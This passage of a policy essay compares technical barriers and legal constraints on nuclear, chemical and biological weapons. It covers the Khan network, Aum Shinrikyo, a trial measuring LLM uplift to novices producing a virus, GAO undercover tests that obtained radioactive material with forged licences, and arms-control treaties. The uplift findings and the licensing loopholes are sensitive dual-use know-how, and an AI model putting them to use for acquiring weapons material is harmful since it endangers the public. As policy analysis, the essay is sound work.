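This concession limits how much safety uninvention could provide. The skill most likely to disappear is that of making compact, reliable weapons for a modern arsenal, but a terrorist group or a government in a hurry might settle for something much worse. History also suggests that missing skills delay a determined state but don't stop it. By 1995, five states besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, and three more were widely thought to have had the capacity.

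The argument is still useful for comparing technical barriers with legal constraints, because here the law could create the technical barrier. A disarmament treaty would at first restrain people who knew how to build a bomb. As they retired, breaking the treaty would become slower and more expensive. Most technical barriers weaken as knowledge accumulates, but this one would get stronger the longer the treaty held. It would also be weakest in the early years, when governments had the least reason to trust one another. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops the idea into a programme of "unmaking", in which states dismantle the materials, skills and institutions of a weapons complex together, so that none of them remains as a basis for rebuilding the others.

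### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for centrifuges that enrich uranium from the European fuel consortium Urenco, and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Commentators called his network a "nuclear Wal-Mart". In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual view that it sped it up.

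Montgomery distinguishes between acquiring a technology (diffusion) and putting it into production (adoption). A buyer then has to integrate it into the rest of its weapons programme while other governments try to stop it. Khan's customers acquired the technology easily but had trouble with every later stage.

The stolen design was part of the problem. Urenco had already abandoned it before Khan stole it, and the drawings were incomplete, inaccurate and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one, which meant changing all its enrichment plans. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, whose figures Montgomery cites, estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design. Countries that developed simpler centrifuges by themselves took two years on average.

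Libya and Iran received the difficult design and some used and broken parts. Khan said they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and technical know-how to use what he sold them. Iran recognised that the original machine was poor but could not test its first centrifuge of a new design until 2009. Organisation was also a weakness. In Pakistan the uranium programme competed with the plutonium programme, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as something to bargain away.

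Buying from one supplier also made the customers easier to catch, because they all used the same parts and intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted it. Knowledge of the shared design later helped the makers of the computer virus Stuxnet sabotage Iran's enrichment plant. The customers' lack of skill also gave governments time to tighten their export controls after discovering the network.

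Montgomery makes a good case that plans and parts are worth much less than they seem. His stronger claim, that the network slowed proliferation overall, depends on what the buyers would have done without it. Libya might have got nowhere anyway. Kemp's comparison is also uncontrolled, because the countries that designed their own centrifuges may have been more capable to begin with. An average of two years is not very reassuring, because it suggests that Pakistan's mistake was to copy a bad design and that a competent state willing to start with a simple one could move quite fast.

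North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery, as he recognises. It chose a better Pakistani design than the other buyers did and was soon making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan had not significantly brought that test forward, but the centrifuges have no doubt enlarged its arsenal since. Stolen technology therefore helped a customer that had the organisation to use it. Pakistan also eventually built a bomb, despite the delays.

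Montgomery observes that the governments most eager for outside help are often the least able to use it. Non-military regimes built around a single ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often but succeed less often. This pattern is fortunate, but it depends on which governments happen to want the weapons, and treaties and export controls cannot preserve it.

### Biological weapons and Aum Shinrikyo

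Biological weapons need no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant, so skill and organisation matter more. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that access to materials and published methods does not reliably predict whether a programme will succeed. Much depends on whether skilled people stay, work together and pass on what they know, which in turn depends on how the programme is managed. An illegal programme needs secrecy, which makes this harder by keeping teams from talking to one another. If she is right, a ban on biological weapons hinders even people who do not fear punishment, because they still have to work in secret.

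Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that failed in this way. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. The cult had money, premises and members with scientific training. But because nobody could safely question the leader's authority, members could easily start ambitious projects but had difficulty judging them honestly.

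One group's failure is not enough evidence to determine how much was due to bad management and how much to a lack of skill. Another group might succeed, especially with better advice.

### A randomised trial with novices

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might supply some of that advice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But this result does not show whether a beginner can do the laboratory work with a chatbot's help.

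Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but no laboratory instructions. They received only a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it and which supplies to request.

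Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

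Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far worse than expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey taken before the trial of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

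| Completion of the three core tasks | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by the survey respondents | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence against the very large effect the planners had assumed, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

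Other measures tended to favour the LLM group. In the cell task, the LLM group had a success rate of 68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for the internet group, and succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent probability that the true factor lay between 0.74 and 2.62. LLMs could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

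In the model from the previous section, the law could offset a 1.4-fold rise in the number of capable actors by making each one about 30 percent less likely to act. At the upper limit of 2.62, the reduction would have to be about 62 percent. These figures are rough illustrations, because success in one exercise does not make someone capable of an attack.

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge always requires a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be difficult, because biologists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Video can evidently convey some of the skill that written instructions leave out, so whether knowledge is tacit depends partly on how people try to communicate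 it.

### What later models might change

Some of the participants' difficulties came from incorrect information rather than a lack of tacit knowledge. When they were assembling DNA, the LLMs often gave them wrong sequences and suggested unsuitable materials, and as beginners they could not always recognise the mistakes. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in Hindustan Times, quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

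Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They confirmed that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and found that advice of this kind became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The novices were therefore held back partly by bad explicit knowledge, which better models can correct. The trial cannot show how many would have succeeded with good advice, because some would still have failed at the bench.

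No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The closest recent evidence comes from computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The LLMs often did better still when working alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered accuracy. The effect is much larger than the uncertain 1.4 found in the laboratory, as one would expect if LLMs supply explicit knowledge much better than manual skill. But the two studies measured different things, so the gap between the figures does not measure the size of the remaining barrier.

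Professional scientists show a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Bad advice is a less convincing explanation for them than for the novices, because they know enough to catch many wrong answers.

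Hong and colleagues also left out several barriers a real attacker would face. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies, pass the screening that some DNA suppliers apply to orders, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they worked alone for eight weeks, and a well-run group could take longer and divide the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

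They also did not test LLMs together with equipment that automates laboratory work. Such equipment could replace some manual skill, but it may itself take time to learn. Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War was unusually successful at buying advanced equipment but, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, still needed time to learn how to operate it.

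## How legal constraints work and whom they bind

Legal constraints on high-hazard technologies take four main forms: criminal prohibitions, licensing requirements, treaty bans and treaties with verification. The first two bind people and companies, while treaties bind governments. Neither can replace the other, because a treaty gives nobody the power to arrest a terrorist, and a government that wants a weapon can exempt its own scientists from the criminal law.

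| Form | Whom it binds | Who looks for breaches | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prohibition | People within the state's jurisdiction | Police, customs officers and intelligence agencies | Trial and imprisonment |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants the material or equipment | The regulator, and sellers who check licences | Refusal, loss of the licence, fines or prosecution |
| Treaty ban | States that have joined | Other states, using their own intelligence | Complaints, sanctions, retaliation or nothing |
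| Verified treaty | States that have joined | International inspectors as well as other states | The inspectors report, and other states decide what to do |

A criminal prohibition on a weapon has to cover preparation as well as use. In April 1995, a month after Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, Japan passed a statute against making or possessing it. The cult had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. The threat of execution had not stopped the cult's members, 13 of whom Japan later executed.

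Under a licensing system, nobody may have the material until an official has approved it, so the regulator can review applicants before they can do harm with it. Licensing is therefore one of the few legal constraints that might stop someone who does not fear punishment, because it can keep the material from them. But this protection depends on officials recognising when applicants lie and on sellers refusing to supply anyone without a valid licence.

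No police force enforces treaties, so when a state breaks a treaty ban, the other members have to notice the violation, agree on what happened and decide whether to respond. Verification mainly helps them notice. Inspectors can enter facilities and check what a government has declared, but they cannot punish the government.

Treaties also bind only the states that join them, and they apply to individuals only through national law. In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to fill both gaps with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the resolution as part of an existing legal basis for controls on synthetic DNA, but predicts that governments will struggle to agree on new obligations.

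### Undercover tests of a licensing system

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing system for radioactive materials three times by trying to cheat it. The system covers materials used in medicine, industry and research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs it with "agreement states", which license users within their own borders. The main fear is a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. It would cause terror and disruption more than mass death, so the material is less dangerous than fissile material or a pathogen. The tests are still useful because people rarely measure the strength of a legal constraint directly.

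Regulators sort the materials into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that handling a category 3 quantity could cause permanent injury after several hours but is unlikely to be fatal. All three tests started from category 3.

In the first test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators invented two companies and applied for one licence from the NRC and one from an agreement state. The NRC's licence arrived in about four weeks, and the investigators used an altered copy to obtain offers from two suppliers for more material than the NRC had approved. The other company had no office, so they withdrew its application when the state's examiners said they would visit. The NRC suspended its licensing programme on June 1, 2007. Eleven days later it issued stricter guidance, which generally required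 a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before a new licence was granted.

The second test checked whether such visits worked. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators rented empty premises for three fictitious companies and made no effort to disguise them as working businesses. Officials who visited turned down two of the licence applications, but in the third case an official accepted the investigators' assurances without looking closely at the business. The investigators used the resulting licence to secure commitments from sellers for a category 2 quantity of radioactive material, which could kill someone exposed to it for hours or days. In 2019 the NRC clarified which applicants counted as unknown and required regulators to visit all of them in person.

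In the third test, GAO did not apply for a licence. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that its investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two vendors, then refused the deliveries so that the material went back. The NRC adds that a third order failed because the licence was identified as a fake. GAO began setting up the companies in 2020, and the NRC learned of the operation in March 2022.

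The three tests included eight attempts to get a licence or a source, four of which succeeded. These are too few attempts, and the tests differ too much, to estimate a general failure rate for a system with about 22,000 licences in 2007. All three unsuccessful applications failed because officials had made or announced a site visit, so the visits seem worthwhile. But they safeguard only the issuing of licences, not the sale of the material. GAO had marked its 2007 recommendation on counterfeiting as implemented because of the new guidance on visits, but that guidance does not address buyers who never apply for a licence.

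GAO proposed making vendors check category 3 licences with the regulator before selling. The NRC agreed and drafted a rule, but in March 2024 its staff told GAO that the commissioners had tied 2–2 on whether to propose it. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman dated June 25, reports that the agency has also not yet added security features to its licences. The NRC expects to finish that work in early 2027.

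In the 2022 test, the investigators did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities directly, because, as Physics Today reports, these have stricter licensing and tracking requirements. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the system guards the most dangerous sources. They do show that a regulator can know about a weakness for years and still lack the votes to fix it.

### Three treaties, three designs

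The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction. They differ in which states they allow to keep weapons and in how compliance is checked.

| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| Who may keep weapons | Five states that had tested one before 1967 | Nobody | Nobody, once existing stocks are gone |
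| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | No inspectors | Inspectors from a dedicated organisation |
| Where a suspected breach goes | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | The Security Council | The organisation's members, then the UN in grave cases |

The NPT binds its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and they accept IAEA safeguards. Each government declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts, take measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved any of it. If the inspectors can account for all the fissile material, they do not need to know what the country's physicists are working on.

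They can do this only for material they know exists. Iraq was a member of the NPT when it ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that agree to it.

According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is a good record, but it covers only countries bound by the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

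The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, including action against itself.

The Soviet Union, one of those five, joined the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,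 defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from the military.

Members of the convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some force, because biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material for inspectors to count. A small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a large one, and much of the equipment is also used to make vaccines. Inspectors could still have made a programme on the Soviet scale much harder to hide.

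*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, counts the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, though it acknowledges that some have violated the ban. Whether the ban succeeded depends on what it was meant to prevent. Governments have hardly ever used biological weapons since 1975, but the treaty failed to stop one of its most important members from making them. Secret production is already a serious failure when an accident or theft involving such a weapon could kill millions.

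The CWC is the most thorough of the three. Each member has to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

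A government can cheat on the Chemical Weapons Convention by leaving something out of its declaration. Members can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over its declared stocks. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin in 2017. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons.

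### Did the NPT slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The NPT's members could have a good record even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and join the treaty, while the 20 that want them stay out. No member will build a bomb, but the treaty will not have changed anyone's behaviour. Researchers call this a selection problem, because countries choose whether to join.

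CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of treaty member. The first never wanted the bomb. The second wanted it but reluctantly joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of civilian technology and the fear of becoming a pariah, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme unattractive. In the third, a new government wants the bomb and regrets that its predecessor joined, but worries that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third types. Outsiders cannot easily tell the three apart, because every government has a reason to claim it never wanted the bomb.

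The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated from its characteristics how likely the country was to ratify the NPT. This estimate is a rough stand-in for how much the country wanted nuclear weapons. They then matched observations of members with very similar observations of non-members. If two countries were about equally likely to join and only one did, a later difference between them is less likely to reflect what they had wanted from the start.

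In the matched sample, non-members had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. If those rates held for ten years, about 50 percent of non-members and 11 percent of members would pursue a weapon at some point. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to acquire a weapon.

This is better evidence than earlier studies provided. Of 13 that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. But matching can only balance observable characteristics. A government that privately wants a bomb is likely to hide it, and that wish could affect both whether the country joins the treaty and what it does afterwards. CSIS says that, by Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity tests, such hidden differences would have to be quite large to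 reverse the finding. Smaller ones could still exaggerate it. There have also been so few nuclear programmes that reclassifying a handful can change the results. CSIS concludes that the treaty's causal effect may never be fully identifiable, because nobody can assign countries to it at random.

The treaty probably reduces proliferation, but the nearly sixfold difference is not a precise measure of how much. The effect may also depend on whether a country already has a nuclear programme. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the non-proliferation regime discouraged countries without a programme from starting one but made countries that already had one less likely to give it up. If this is right, rules do much more good when they are in place before a country starts a programme.

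### Treaties in general

The record of treaties as a whole is much worse. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls legally binding treaties the strongest governance tool because they give all states the same clear obligations. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, asked whether treaties change how states behave. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims.

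Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty designs and found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature drafters control that showed potential to make treaties more effective. The Global Strategy Lab, Hoffman's institute, reports that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. It advises that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement.

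This doesn't contradict Fuhrmann and Lupu, because a finding about most treaties allows for exceptions, and the NPT is unusual in several ways. Its inspectors can concentrate on a scarce material, and most of its members have never shown much interest in nuclear weapons. Some countries are also willing to enforce it with sanctions and even military force, as CSIS notes, although its text sets no penalties.

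A lack of enforcement may also explain why oversight on its own seems to achieve so little. By Becker's condition, better inspections add no deterrence when the penalty is zero. The same reasoning suggests that penalties need inspections, since sanctions do little to deter a government that expects to keep its programme secret, as the Soviet Union did for most of two decades.

The advice to avoid treaties without enforcement is harder to justify. States choose how strict to make a treaty as well as whether to join it. They may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, as in trade agreements that benefit every party. Adding sanctions to a treaty that its members don't want to comply with might therefore only reduce its membership. The BWC has weak enforcement, but the world would not obviously be safer without it, since it gives governments a reason to pass criminal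 laws and scientists a reason to refuse weapons work.

### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether arms control succeeds depends on its desirability and feasibility. Governments find a restriction desirable when a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of upsetting the political order or starting an arms race. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones but also uniquely effective, so the nuclear powers have kept them while joining a ban on chemical weapons.

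Governments are most willing to ban weapons they can do without, and might have left many of those weapons unused anyway, so it is hard to give treaties much credit for their successes. Scharre and Lamberth do not think low military value fully explains why governments hold back. Chemical weapons have some military value, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most governments have refrained from using them.

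They attribute much of this restraint to reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which James Morrow found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. An agreement's legal status seems to make little difference. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while the informal Australia Group has coordinated restrictions on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985.

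Reciprocity works much less well against some of the actors who matter most. A terrorist group has no cities for its victims to threaten. A government can gas its own citizens, as Syria's did, without expecting them to retaliate in kind. A state that secretly breaks a treaty has little to fear from reciprocity until someone finds out.

In Scharre and Lamberth's account, a legal constraint is feasible when its rules are clear, states can comply in practice, they can verify that others are complying, and the number of states whose cooperation is essential is small. Clarity depends mostly on drafting. Before the First World War, states had banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking that rule. A simple ban on gas would have closed the loophole.

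A state's ability to comply with a rule depends on how the weapon works in practice. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant crews. Germany tried to follow the rule at first, then gave up. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the Blitz followed. These technical problems were not technical barriers, because the submarines and bombers were capable of doing what the rules forbade.

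The other two feasibility conditions do depend on technical barriers. Few states have to agree when few can build the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth give nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and space weapons as examples, and say the United States and the Soviet Union could make complicated treaties work partly because there were only two of them. Suppose each state whose cooperation is essential has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking an agreement in a given year. The chance that no state breaks the agreement that year is 98 percent if it needs two such states, but only 61 percent if it needs 50. Reciprocity would make the larger agreement even more fragile, because one violation can provoke others.

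Verification is also easier when a weapon requires something large or scarce. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, perhaps because its members assumed they could see one another building battleships. Enrichment plants were once almost as conspicuous, and fissile material is still scarce enough for inspectors to count. Pathogens are neither large nor scarce, which is one reason the BWC has been so difficult to verify. If someone found a cheap, compact way of making fissile material, the NPT would depend on more states keeping their promises, and inspectors would find it harder to tell whether they had.

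## Barriers built on purpose and laws that keep barriers in place

Governments can pass laws that create technical barriers or keep existing ones high. Many safeguards around nuclear and biological technology combine legal and technical measures in this way.

A mandated barrier is an engineered barrier that the law requires somebody to install, such as a coded lock on a weapon. A supply restriction is a law that keeps a latent barrier high by limiting who can buy a scarce material or machine. For example, an enrichment plant is hard to build even without legal restrictions, but much easier for a government that can order the parts from abroad, so a law against selling those parts keeps the plant hard to build.

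Two tests help to sort the cases. One is how much protection would remain if governments repealed the law, which shows how much is already built into equipment and materials. The other is how much would remain if the technology became cheap, which shows how much depends on scarcity.

| Safeguard | If governments repealed the law | If the technology became cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Locks already fitted would go on working, but new weapons might lack them | No protection against a weapon that somebody builds without a lock |
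| Low-enriched fuel for research reactors | Converted reactors would keep running on it until someone supplied the old fuel again | A thief could enrich the stolen fuel |
| Nuclear export controls | Suppliers could sell at once, though buyers would still have to learn to use the goods | Buyers would make the goods at home |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers could stop, though some would carry on | Users would make DNA themselves, unless their machines also screened |

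### Proliferation resistance

Nuclear engineers use the term "proliferation resistance", which the IAEA defined in 2002. According to *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023), the term covers whatever makes it harder for a state that wants nuclear weapons to divert material from its declared peaceful use in a civilian nuclear system, produce material without declaring it or misuse the technology. The degree of resistance depends on both intrinsic features of the technical design and extrinsic measures, such as treaties and inspections, which come from states' decisions and undertakings.

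The size of a fuel assembly, the bundle of rods or plates that operators load into a reactor, is an example of an intrinsic feature. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022), a paper from the Generation IV International Forum, a group that develops new reactor designs, recommends that one assembly hold much less material than the IAEA thinks might be enough for a bomb. Anyone stealing fuel for a bomb would then have to take many assemblies. Solid assemblies also help inspectors, who can count them one by one. Some molten salt reactors use liquid fuel, which inspectors would have to measure in bulk.

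The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic only roughly matches the one between technical barriers and legal constraints. Scherer and colleagues count security forces and their equipment as extrinsic, although a fence around a plant is an engineered barrier. The definition also covers only actions by states. Theft by terrorists comes under a separate heading, "physical protection", and a feature that works very well against a thief may do little to stop the government that owns the reactor.

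People also often misread "resistant" as "proliferation proof", according to a glossary from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Zentner, in *Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that nobody has yet found a proliferation-proof system. He adds that a good resistance score does not justify relaxing inspections, export controls or scrutiny of the buyer, because even with a resistant design the buyer can learn skills that are useful in a weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA's assessment method accordingly treats intrinsic features and extrinsic measures as essential, but neither as sufficient on its own.

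Zentner describes a French method of measuring proliferation resistance in which a panel of experts scores each barrier and adds up the scores. A strong barrier can then make up for a weak one in the total, but a government that wants a bomb will look for the easiest route. The Generation IV forum's method avoids this problem by following each possible route from start to finish. An IAEA study of a proposed South Korean fuel cycle concluded that a system's robustness depends on how its parts work together, so having many barriers does not guarantee it.

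### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody, including the soldiers who guard it, can arm the weapon without the code. In late 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by very few American soldiers. The bombs were legally in American custody, but it would not have taken much force to seize them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

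If a later president had cancelled the order, the locks already in place would have kept working. They protect against thieves and disobedient officers but do not restrain the government that holds the codes. They also do not stop anyone who can build their own weapon, so they are useful only while weapons remain hard to make.

Such controls constrained a state when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads were left on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine had many engineers who had worked on Soviet missiles, and some analysts thought they could get round the controls within a year or two. Ukraine instead joined the NPT in 1994 and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. It had other reasons to do this, including money, security assurances and pressure from Washington and Moscow. But because of the codes, negotiators were dealing with a government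 that could not yet fire the missiles.

Armed forces have often disliked these locks, because a commander who never receives the code cannot fire when ordered to. This was one reason American missile submarines did not have them during the Cold War. Britain's last air-dropped nuclear bombs, which the Royal Air Force retired in 1998, used a simple key like that of a bicycle lock. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros until 1977, so that nobody would be without it in a crisis. The air force has disputed this, but if Blair was right, the people operating the locks had made a barrier the government required almost useless.

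### Converting research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, rather than electricity. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied them to dozens of countries. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and some of this fuel was weapons-grade. Much of it ended up at universities and institutes that had never planned to guard weapons material.

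In 1978 the US Department of Energy began developing fuels that would let research reactors run on low-enriched uranium. A 1992 law then allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors whose operators had agreed to switch once a suitable fuel existed. Congress thus restricted supply to get operators to adopt an engineered barrier. More than 100 reactors and isotope plants have converted or shut down.

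Conversion to low-enriched fuel means that a group that steals the fuel would need an enrichment plant to make a bomb, which it would not need with weapons-grade uranium. This barrier does not depend on secret codes or honest guards. It would fail if enrichment became cheap and compact, and it does little against a state that already has an enrichment plant.

Conversion also reduces the neutron output of some reactors, which makes experiments slower or less precise, and a few high-performance reactors still have no suitable fuel to convert to. Despite American objections, Germany opened a research reactor near Munich in 2004 that ran on highly enriched uranium from Russia. The American statute could restrict supply only as long as other suppliers cooperated.

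### Nuclear export controls

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Its members agree which goods need an export licence and what conditions the buyer must meet, such as accepting IAEA safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors learned how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme, the group added a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

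The group has 48 members but no treaty. Each government applies the guidelines through its own licensing law, under which it can prosecute companies that break them. A government that ignores the guidelines faces little more than complaints from the other members.

Export controls, such as American limits on sales of advanced AI chips, restrict supply without changing the technology itself. If governments repealed them, manufacturers could ship their goods the next day. Buyers might still struggle to use the goods, as most of A. Q. Khan's customers did, so some of the latent barrier would remain. If buyers could easily make the technology themselves, the controls would have nothing left to restrict. North Korea partly escaped them by learning to make its own centrifuge parts, which it then no longer had to import. Refusing a licence may even encourage a buyer to learn how to make the goods.

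Officials can also make exceptions to an export control, which is hard to do with a technical barrier such as a fuel or a lock. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, although India had not joined the NPT and its nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. Supporters hoped the exemption would draw India closer to the rules. Critics thought other countries would conclude that the suppliers' conditions were negotiable. Both sides were probably right, and the group could not have made the exception without damaging its credibility.

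### Screening DNA orders

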